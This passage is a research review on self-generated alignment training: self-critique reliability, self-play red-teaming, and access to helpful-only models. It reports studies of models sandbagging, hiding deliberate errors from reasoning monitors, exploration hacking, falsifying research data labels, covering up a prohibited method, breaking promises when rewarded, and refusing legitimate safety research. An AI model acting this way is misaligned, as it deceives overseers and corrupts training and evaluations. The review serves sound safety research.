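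Earlier work on self-rewarding also found that unreliable judgement limited the method. In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), Llama models ranked five of their own answers to each prompt, using DPO's implicit reward instead of a written critique, and trained on the best and worst. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and math questions.

| Model and source of the ranking | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
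|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the model itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, the model itself with CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2, outside judge | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3, the model itself | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, the model itself with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, outside judge | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Training Llama 2 on its own answers with an outside judge raised its accuracy by 10 points, so those answers still contained plenty to learn from. However, the judge had the correct answers, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary judge would achieve.

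CREAM reduces the damage by checking whether the current model and its previous version rank answers in the same order:

$$L=C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)$$

$C$ is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, $y^+$ is the answer ranked best and $y^-$ the one ranked worst. The second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped, so training is ordinary DPO when the versions always agree, and the loss favors neither answer when they agree half the time. In plain self-rewarding, successive versions of Llama 3 agreed on only 39% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With CREAM they agreed on 73%, and on 92% a round later. But two versions can agree and both be wrong, and even with CREAM the model ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly.

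In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured Mistral 7B's preferences in two ways, by asking it to grade its answers and by calculating the implicit reward. The two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance, and three rounds of training didn't change this. When asked to judge, the model picked the better answer in a standard test only about 50% of the time, while the version already tuned to follow instructions did so about 60% of the time.

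The instruction-tuned version seemed to improve anyway. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers nearly doubled in length. After correction for length, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues then penalized disagreement between the two methods and trained only on pairs where the methods agreed. Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% for training with an outside reward model. So a model's own judgement can be good enough to use as a training signal if the developer trains that judgement and discards the doubtful cases.

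Both studies used small models and measured general ability, not safety. They show that improving a model's answers doesn't automatically improve its judgement, because plain self-rewarding doesn't train judgement directly. They don't show that alignment makes judgement worse. The Llama 3.2 3B model described earlier, which became a poorer grader of its own safety answers, is closer to evidence that it does, but that model was learning from its own bad labels.

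### The case that aligned models make better critics

A model may recognize a bad answer more easily than it can avoid writing one. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in instruction-tuned models that had to follow a list of principles. The models rated their drafts from 1 to 5 on each principle and revised them only if a rating fell below 3. This helped the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, follow the principles better, and was especially good at removing rare but serious violations.

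The rating step protects sound drafts from needless revision, but it also makes mistakes, so the arithmetic in the first table applies to it too. The wording of the request can also prevent needless revision. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) found in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* that asking for a refusal only "if necessary" and listing the kinds of harm to look for stopped their models from rewriting harmless drafts.

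Developers can also train the critic. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a draft, examines it against the principles and decides whether to keep or revise it. The researchers first fine-tuned five open models on critiques and revisions that GPT-4.1 wrote. They removed many of the examples in which GPT-4.1 kept the draft, so that two-thirds of the remaining examples included a revision.

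They then used reinforcement learning to reward revisions that a judge preferred to the draft. A model could exploit this reward by writing worse drafts, which are easier to improve. To prevent that, the judge also compared each draft with an answer from a frozen copy of the original model and penalized drafts that lost. On principles absent from training, the judge preferred the trained models' answers to those from prompted self-critique in 67% to 87% of comparisons. The rate of refusals under attack did not change significantly.

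This is good evidence that training can improve self-critique. The method also worked when an earlier copy of the model served as the judge, although GPT-4.1 supplied the first examples. But the win rates measure only the final answers, so a critic that often revises sound drafts could still score well if its revisions are harmless.

Critique and revision also work well where bad drafts are common. *Statutory AI* (2026) tested 1,000 prompts and found that harmful answers fell by at least 42 percentage points with Constitutional AI and at least 52 when the critic applied legal norms. A 52-point fall requires that more than half of the original answers were harmful, so the result is weak evidence about models that rarely fail.

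The evidence on more capable models is mixed. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to math, knowledge and reasoning problems. Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking solutions, but stronger models made mistakes that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of wrong math solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

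In self-critique, the same model writes and critiques, so as it gets better at both, it could catch a larger, smaller or unchanged share of its own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found differences even among leading models checking difficult math. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, GPT-5 was a more reliable critic of itself, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct. These differences in math capability may not carry over to safety.

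### Flaws that a critic overlooks in its own work

A model can miss a flaw simply because the draft appears as its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's answer. The "blind spot" is the share of corrections lost when the error moves from the first place to the second:

$$B=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

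Across 14 models without reasoning training, $B$ averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors from a user would correct about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely show a model correcting itself. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76%.

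Constitutional AI prompts the model for a critique, so it may avoid much of this problem. Real errors were also harder for models to catch than planted ones. When Tsui presented models' real errors as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They probably couldn't recognize most of the others.

Asking for an evaluation doesn't remove the bias completely. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. When the models rated code in a new conversation, a working sample had a 99% chance of scoring above a broken one. That chance fell to 89% when a model rated its code in the same response and 92% when it did so in the next turn. The models mainly rated broken code too highly, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

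Zhang's pipeline generated the critique in the same conversation as the draft, the arrangement that produced this bias. Moving the draft to a new conversation would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't remove errors that come from the model's own beliefs. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions, each in a new conversation with the writer's identity hidden. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. At those odds, a critic that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% to 79% of its own.

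The first table assumes that the catch rate stays at 80%, which is too optimistic because the critic and the model share blind spots. Suppose a critic can't detect 10% of a model's flaws and catches 89% of the rest, for an overall catch rate of 80%. Once training has removed nine-tenths of the detectable flaws, more than half of the remaining flaws are undetectable to the critic, and its catch rate falls to 42% even though it still catches 89% of the detectable ones.

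Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have given it themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

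where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B 67% correct, although the Llama model was actually more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions).

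Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. A developer therefore can't assume that two well-trained models will catch each other's flaws, although the trend doesn't prove that alignment causes the similarity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated between language models and specialized grading models, and that paying for a vendor's higher tier didn't fix this.

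### Critics that refuse to look

Safety training can also stop a critic from assessing harmful text. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model asked whether an abusive statement about women was toxic replied, "I cannot generate text that is toxic." The model evidently associated the text with harm, but its reply was useless as a critique. The revision step can fail too. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that decline to rewrite hateful text to remove the hate.

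Removing refusals from the critic is a risky solution. Chacón Menke and Tan did this to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had them critique their own answers to 90 harmful requests. The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

The alteration damaged Qwen's moral judgement much more on yes-or-no questions than on multiple-choice ones. When asked whether an action was wrong, Qwen almost always answered no, so its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. On multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.1%. Qwen also lost 9 points on a math test, so the alteration affected more than its moral judgement.

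The altered Llama 3.1 had a different problem. It often recognized the harm but then added a warning instead of removing the dangerous content. A correct critique can therefore still produce a bad training example.

These results favor having a helpful-only or refusal-removed model write the flawed drafts and the aligned model, with its judgement intact, criticize them. The developer would then control how many drafts are flawed, which solves the problem in the first table. However, the flaws might not be the ones the aligned model still has.

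### Testing critics at each stage of alignment

The most direct test would have one model critique the same drafts at successive stages of alignment, for which the released stages of Olmo 3 would be suitable. Half the drafts could contain planted flaws, such as a dangerous instruction, a false claim or praise that hides a serious problem, and the rest would be sound versions of the same answers. Researchers should separately count flaws caught, wrong objections and refusals to assess, because a single accuracy score could hide that a model catches more flaws only by objecting to everything.

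Critics from every stage must review the same drafts, or a later critic could look worse only because the later model's flaws are subtler. But a critic can look better on fixed drafts than it is on its own work, as Khullar and colleagues found. A second set should therefore contain each stage's own drafts, and people should mark the flaws in them. Comparing results on the two sets would show whether a decline came from worse judgement or subtler flaws.

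The first table also gives a standard for judging the results. For 80% of corrections to be right, the catch rate must be 16 times the rate of wrong objections when a fifth of drafts are flawed, and 396 times when one in a hundred is flawed. A critic that improves with alignment could still fall far short of the second ratio. Measuring that ratio would also take a large test set, because a critic that wrongly objects to 0.2% of sound drafts makes only about two such mistakes per thousand sound drafts.

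## Whether a model could withhold the signal on purpose

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests. This result shows that the model defends well only if the attacks were strong. The attacks came from a separate model, GPT-Red. If Astra had attacked itself, as the model in Self-RedTeam does, it might have scored well by writing weaker attacks than it could.

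A developer can count refusals, as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam's attacker, but deliberately weak attacks and critiques look like evidence of safety. On the fading view, a model stops supplying bad examples because it has become safer. A model that only seems aligned could also stop, to protect goals that more training might change. The developer sees the same falling attack success rate in both cases, and could end training while a misaligned model still needs it.

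Self-play offers some protection against deliberate withholding, because it rewards the attacker for succeeding. Contrastive prompting and the critiques in Constitutional AI lack this protection, because neither rewards the model for a more convincing bad answer or a sharper critique.

### Telling a weak attacker from a strong defender

Attackers can also become weak unintentionally. In Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks became less varied over 24 rounds of training, even when the defender was learning too. Tava traces this mainly to a reward that counts only success. Attacks similar to earlier winners succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks similar to earlier failures, so training kept favoring them. A defender that learns to block those few attacks will look safe. According to *Reflections and Fragments* (2026),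 attackers can also weaken when the attacker and defender share weights, because an update that helps the defender can undo one that helped the attacker.

A developer can separate the attacker's part in a falling success rate from the defender's by keeping an old defender as a fixed reference. Let $s_{a,d}$ be the success rate of the attacker from stage $a$ against the defender from stage $d$. Between stages 0 and 1, the overall change is

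$$\frac{s_{1,1}}{s_{0,0}}=\frac{s_{1,0}}{s_{0,0}}\times\frac{s_{1,1}}{s_{1,0}}$$

The first factor on the right measures the change in the attacker against the old defender, and the second measures the change in the defender. Suppose success falls from 20% to 2%, and the new attacks succeed 4% of the time against the old defender. The attacker has then become five times weaker and the defender only twice as strong. Several reference defenders are better than one, because an attacker may do worse against an old defender simply because it has adapted to the current one. GPT-Red's later attackers passed a test of this kind and beat defenders from nearly every stage.

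Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other trains. This gives a similar check without extra work, because if attack success drops while the defender is frozen, a change in the defender can't be the cause.

The developer also needs an attacker that was not used in training. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacker whose output it had not used as training data. Together, the two checks have four possible results.

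| The model's attacks on an old defender | Independent attacks on the current defender | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed as often as before | Rarely succeed | The defender has become stronger |
| Succeed less often | Often succeed | The attacker has become weaker |
| Succeed as often as before | Often succeed | The defender resists only the kinds of attack it trained on |
| Succeed less often | Rarely succeed | The attacker is weaker and the defender is strong, or both attackers miss the same flaws |

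The equivalent check for a critic is the test with planted flaws described earlier. If the critic only chooses between two answers, its score can sometimes reveal intent. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss and similar complaints. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores about 50% by guessing, and only someone who does know them can reliably score much lower. On 100 pairs, a guesser gets 35 or fewer right about 0.2% of the time. But small models that the researchers asked to underperform tended to favor one answer position instead of avoiding the right answer, so a score near chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

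### Recovering a hidden ability

If a developer suspects that an attacker or critic is holding back, the obvious remedy is to train it to do better. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this remedy in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

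On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning without examples was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on math, because the locked model imitated a model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

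In one task, which resembled self-critique, GPT-4 put mistakes into working code and explained them, and the locked model had to find the mistakes. A few examples helped a great deal, but even with many, the model did much worse than it did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think it couldn't imitate the example critiques closely enough.

Password-locked models don't act to protect their hidden ability from training. A model that did could avoid producing the answers that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. It would have to do this very consistently, because if it made a real effort on even 1% of its attempts, GRPO would have a good answer to reinforce in about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

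*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Qwen3 14B to underperform on chosen tasks, then used GRPO to try to recover the ability. A model that was only instructed to underperform at writing code for graphics chips regained its ability within 100 training steps, while the version trained to underperform kept scoring low for more than 500.

In another experiment, the model underperformed only when a coding task appeared to be part of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of the tests on ordinary tasks and about 20% on the apparent evaluations. Reinforcement learning did little to raise the score of a heavily trained version but at least doubled the score of a lightly trained one. On biology questions, a single training run made a similar model better in ordinary contexts and worse in apparent evaluations, although the reward favored correct answers in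 both.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked much better because it doesn't depend on what the model tries. On the biology questions, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98% in what looked like evaluations. On the coding tasks, the heavily trained version recovered after about 100 steps on selected answers from a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, so the examples don't have to come from a stronger model.

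Jang and colleagues also found that models had more trouble resisting training when tasks gave partial credit, because even poor attempts then earned different rewards. This is a reason to score attacks on a scale or compare them in pairs instead of only counting successes.

Good examples may not exist for an attacker that is already better than people, as GPT-Red is on some tests. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studies this problem in models trained to sandbag on math, science and coding. Fine-tuning on weak examples disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning could then recover the full ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the models to exploit the grader's mistakes.

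The Decoder reports limits to the method in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. With a very weak supervisor, the share of ability recovered fell from 88% to 36% on math and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the models learned to answer correctly in training but could still sandbag afterwards. Sandbagging afterwards is a serious problem for safety evaluations but a smaller one for self-play, where the developer needs strong attacks only during training.

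### Detecting sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could recognize sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. The team also gave models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

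The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Training on one correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. A developer could routinely fine-tune every attacker on a few strong attacks, without first checking whether it was sandbagging. But examples from other tasks didn't reliably help, and neither did training the models not to refuse. So a model trained not to refuse may not be attacking as well as it can.

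Passing one detector is weak evidence that a model is honest. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that reliably caught one sandbagging model could miss a later version adapted to the detector.

Sandbagging seems to be getting harder to detect in newer models. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, whereas it caught nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI only mentioned that it was monitoring the reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging. The test therefore shows that Astra can hide most of its deliberate errors from the monitor when instructed to, but gives no evidence that it would do so on its own.

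### Withholding without special training

An aligned model might withhold the signal for a well-meaning reason. If a developer asks it to write a convincing example of fraud, it may object to the task and write a poor one. The training data are then as bad as if the model had done this to protect a bad goal.

*Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* provides some evidence of this milder kind. It describes models that gave slightly less detailed advice about antidepressants when the user mentioned a plan to rob a bank, although nothing in the prompt suggested that underperforming would be useful. Prompts that ask a model to write attacks also imply bad intent, so they could have a similar effect.

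Jang and colleagues asked leading models questions about dangerous biology. The models had not been specially trained to underperform. When the prompt said little about training, they mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers on purpose to avoid spreading harmful information. They rarely reasoned about how their answers would change them. When the prompt gave much more information and encouragement, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

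Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't engage in exploration hacking spontaneously, but one of their results fits this conclusion poorly. Twelve models could learn about their training by reading files in a simulated workspace. Even when the files gave the least information, a judge model classified 17.9% of the answers as exploration hacking. That figure may overstate the behavior, because no real training took place and the judge relied on the models' stated reasoning, but the behavior still doesn't seem rare.

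Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for sabotage in tasks closer to self-generated training. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four models assisted with safety research at a simulated AI company, including writing data to train other models or themselves. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for instance when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusals are much easier for a developer to handle than hidden sabotage. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice.

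Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found covert behavior when it gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is strong evidence that a released model can corrupt research data without being specially trained to. Astra's lower rate is harder to interpret because Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test.

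Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs, in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. At its original rate, it would have falsified labels in about 34 of those runs. So explaining the purpose of a task can matter, and a developer could try telling an attacker that its attacks will make a model safer.

A model can also underperform to hide an earlier violation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) describes an early version of the model that got the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer shouldn't be too accurate. Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In a later document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging, but monitoring can miss cases.

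Some people who work on the problem are more worried than these results suggest. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. His concern is informed, but the quote includes no measurements.

### Measuring it in self-training

None of these experiments had a model supply attacks or critiques for its own safety training. A direct test would ask an ordinary aligned model to attack the same fixed defender under different prompts. Some prompts would tell the attacker that its attacks will be used to train it, and others that they will be used to train an unrelated model. Souly and colleagues varied their tasks in a similar way. A separate pair of prompts would either explain or omit the safety purpose.

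The two motives would have different effects. If the model is protecting itself from change, its attacks should be weaker when it is told they will be used to train it. If it objects to writing harmful text, its attacks should be stronger when the purpose is explained, and which model they will train should matter less. About 200 attacks per description of their use would usually be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 20% to 10%. Detecting a fall to 18% would take about 6,000.

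It is also unknown whether ordinary training removes withholding once it exists. Jang and colleagues list alignment training among the settings at risk, but they tested only dangerous knowledge and coding. Researchers could train a model to hold back as an attacker, put it through normal self-play, and regularly test its attacks on a frozen defender. If its success rate recovered without added examples of strong attacks, the attacker's reward would be a sufficient safeguard against that kind of withholding. If it recovered only after fine-tuning on such examples, developers would need to get them from outside the model.

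## What follows for keeping and sharing helpful-only models

A developer whose model refuses to write attacks, or writes weak ones, can get stronger examples from a helpful-only model. OpenAI used one as the starting attacker in GPT-Red's controlled experiments. But a helpful-only model will also help anyone with access plan a crime, so a developer has to decide whether to keep one, how closely to guard it, and whether people outside the company may use it. That decision affects more than training data, because companies also use these models to test for dangerous abilities, and researchers use models without safety training to study how misalignment arises.

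### How developers make and use them

Developers create helpful-only models through post-training, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. A developer that didn't save one can therefore make another if it still has the base model and the training recipe, though it has to pay for the training again. Storing a saved model is cheap by comparison, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, but guarding it costs more than storing it.

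Anthropic uses helpful-only versions mainly because refusals lower a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers tests of whether the model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. Refusals could lower scores on several of these tests, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model generally used that snapshot too.

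A few refusals can change the outcome of such a test. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. If a refusal counts as zero, a model that would otherwise score 0.81 would fall below the threshold by refusing 2% of its attempts.

However, the helpful-only version is an imperfect stand-in. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic saw the same in the previous model and doesn't think it affected the conclusions. But a developer who wants such a model to write bad answers still needs to count its refusals. Testers also found that the model made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as figures, and Anthropic thinks these problems may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the two versions differ in more than their willingness to help,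 so a test of one doesn't exactly measure the other.

Comparing the versions can also help detect sandbagging. If the final model scores much lower than the helpful-only one without openly refusing, the developer has a reason to investigate. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, describes a related check in which Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging or refusals in 1,000 transcripts of tests of dangerous abilities. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. The commentary objects that the check relies on a sandbagging model revealing its plan in its visible reasoning, which models may stop doing just when the danger is greatest.

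### Reward-seeking in o3

Research on how misalignment arises may need several versions of a model from before its safety training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, wanted to know whether such training teaches a model reward-seeking, meaning pleasing its grader instead of doing what users and developers want.

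A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, researchers have to make a model believe that the grader rewards something else. Saying so in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

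Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to, say, code with single quotes. A second set described another authority that favors double quotes. That authority was either the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, which was included as a control because it should matter little. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on both sets and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies couldn't simply imitate the behavior.

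The measure compares how the two copies then write code:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of programs with a feature, such as single quotes, when the model believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and $p_2$ is the share when those beliefs are reversed. A positive $\Delta$ means the model tends to follow the grader over the other authority. Differences between shares close to 0 or 1 are easier to see in log-odds than in the shares themselves.

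To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The measure identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. This may be because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

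The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

They then tested honesty. In one set of beliefs, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on finishing the task at any cost. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or leave the task unfinished.

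| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and rose more than sixtyfold at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The difference between the columns is better evidence than either column alone, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty was enough to cause this.

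Safety training could have hidden the result. A model trained to keep its promises might have kept them under both beliefs, even if it still cared mainly about the grader. Saving earlier checkpoints mattered too, because the late one alone couldn't have shown that the tendency grew during training. But the released o3 went through safety training, so these rates don't describe how it behaves.

The study also suggests a risk for developers who want an attacker without safety training. A late checkpoint from a run like this may attack well but also readily exploit mistakes in the judge that rewards it.

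### Who outside the companies has access

Outsiders do get access to helpful-only models, but mostly for specific tests around a release. OpenAI had experts try biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and let organizations that test cybersecurity and biosafety use models with and without safety mitigations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists access to a helpful-only or base model in OpenAI's entry. This access was through an API, which lets outsiders query a model without holding its weights. The longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks.

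*Model access for third-parties*, an online post from mid-2026, and the comments on it describe more recent cases. One commenter wrote that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Another wrote that Apollo did not have access to Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

| Outsiders | Model | What they could use |
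|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on biological risk | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version |
| Cybersecurity and biosafety testers | GPT-5 | Versions with and without safety mitigations |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Railfree" version, before release |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both |
| Apollo Research | o3 | Checkpoints without safety training, in joint research with OpenAI |
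| Vetted biomedical and cybersecurity organizations | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The released model with looser safeguards |

The last row describes a different kind of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity in Fable. Mythos therefore still has its harmlessness training and can refuse. Users approved for Mythos get a model without some of the outer filters, but they don't get a helpful-only model.

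Access also comes with conditions on publishing. OpenAI's outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, outputs are confidential if they come from a model version that the public can't use at the time of publication. A helpful-only version normally stays private, so a researcher could need written approval to publish its outputs even after the ordinary version is released.

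### What the EU Code provides

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed public rules on this kind of access. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies can also comply in another way. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models, start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

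The full text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers helpful-only models in two places. First, teams that evaluate a model for systemic risks, including outside teams, must get adequate access to it. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", and to the model's internal activity and reasoning. Second, after release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations.

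The words "if it exists" mean that a company that never made a helpful-only version doesn't have to create one for evaluators, and a company that deleted its copy could argue that it has none to share. Either company would still have to offer the version with the fewest mitigations, but that version might refuse many of the tests. A company can also skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

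The Code wouldn't give outside researchers a clear claim to four checkpoints from the middle of a training run either, which is what Højmark and colleagues used. Its access rules are meant for assessing risks from a particular model, and after release they cover versions that correspond to the one on sale.

The Code is more generous on time and publication than the practice described above. It suggests at least 20 business days (four weeks) for most evaluations, compared with OpenAI's maximum of three weeks. Under the Code, a company normally can't delay publication of tests done after release by more than 30 business days, while OpenAI's contract excerpts for testing before release set no deadline for approval. Companies also need permission to train on material from evaluators' tests after release, so a new failure found by an outside evaluator doesn't automatically become alignment data.

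### The case for wider access

Supporters of wider access argue first that outsiders need to be able to check the companies' results. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the o3 experiment, because it requires the checkpoints and the ability to retrain them. Højmark and colleagues considered and rejected several other explanations for the growing gap, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better. Other researchers may think of explanations that Højmark and colleagues missed, but they would have to ask OpenAI to run the tests.

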